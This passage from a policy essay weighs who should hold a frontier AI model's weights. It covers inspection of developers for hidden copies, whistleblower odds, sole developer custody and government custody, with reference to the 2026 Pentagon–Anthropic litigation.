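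Inspectors could count the developer's chips, install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed, and compare records of what the chips did with the work the developer declared. Suppose the developer has 10,000 accelerators, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 99% of those hours. The remaining 72,000 would still be enough to run a hidden copy on 59 chips all month. The records would be much better at exposing a secret second training run. If the original run used all 10,000 chips for 90 days, the unexplained hours over another 90 days would be only 1% of what that run needed. Inspectors would have to watch for retraining too, because a developer that has destroyed its weights still has the data and knowledge to train a similar model.

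MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, says in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that attestation could supply some of the evidence. An inspector could use it to confirm that the model being examined is the one in service, without seeing its weights. But Scher and Thiergart say existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and most of the methods they describe need years of research. They argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A government could probably inspect a company under its own laws sooner than it could persuade a rival state to admit inspectors.

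Scher and Thiergart also consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work. As an illustration, suppose ten people know about a hidden copy and each has a 10% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is 65%, compared with 19% if only two people know. The usual security advice to limit how many people have access to the weights makes theft by an employee less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could expose a secret copy kept by management.

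One approach Scher and Thiergart find promising is to prevent weights from leaving a data centre and monitor that building closely. This favours joint custody from the start of training over destroying the weights later. Inspectors have only one building to watch if they arrive before training begins, but if they arrive afterwards they have to rule out copies anywhere in the world.

### Leaving the weights with the developer

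The simplest alternative is for the developer to keep the weights and sell the agency access through an API. The best argument for this is that if the developer can copy its weights regardless of what the other parties do, a second copy at the host adds a target without removing the first. Suppose each site independently has a 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year. Adding the host then raises the combined risk from 2% to about 4%. Shared custody has to reduce the risk at the host enough to justify keeping a copy there.

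Sole custody also makes responsibility clearer, because the developer answers for every copy, as a commanding officer does for a COMSEC account. If weights leak from the worked arrangement, the host can blame the chips, the developer can blame the host's guards, and the agency can say that two officers at the developer signed the request.

A developer acting alone can also repair a security flaw within hours. In the worked arrangement, four officers in two organisations must approve the repaired program, and the flawed version keeps running until they do.

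This arrangement is simple, but it makes the agency dependent on the developer. The developer can change its terms, shut down the model or obey an order to suspend it, and without confidential computing it may be able to read the agency's prompts. The agency may find this acceptable for routine office work that could move to another supplier's model within a few days.

### Giving the weights to the government

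A military commander needs to know that a system will work during an operation. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon said it could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time". If the agency holds the weights and the whole key in its own building, nobody outside the government can stop the model. Approval can also pass down one chain of command without a 24-hour wait for an escrow agent. Military leaders made the same argument about the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

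Another argument rests on democratic responsibility. MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said military authority and operational control belong to the government, not a technology company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain an agency, but the public has no comparable control over a company's managers.

The Pentagon's fears about Anthropic had more basis in principle than in fact. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. In August 2026 the court set aside the exclusion and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under a different law, according to Defense News'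 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November.

The dispute suggests that the Pentagon would reject the worked arrangement as it stands. The Pentagon excluded a supplier that could not even switch off a running model, and this arrangement would let the developer stop one by withholding the approval it must renew every 30 days. The Pentagon might accept the terms if approvals lasted 180 days and an escrow agent could act within an hour, but both changes would weaken the developer's veto, much as demands for speed weakened the Atomic Energy Commission's.

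If the government alone holds the weights, the developer loses any technical means of limiting what the agency does. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were already only contractual, and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. An agency with readable weights could also retrain the model to remove its built-in limits, and a spy inside the agency could steal the weights.

Government custody would not end dependence on the developer either. The developer would still have its original copy, and the agency would still want newer models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". To become independent of the developer, the government would have to train its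 own models or take over the developer's training.
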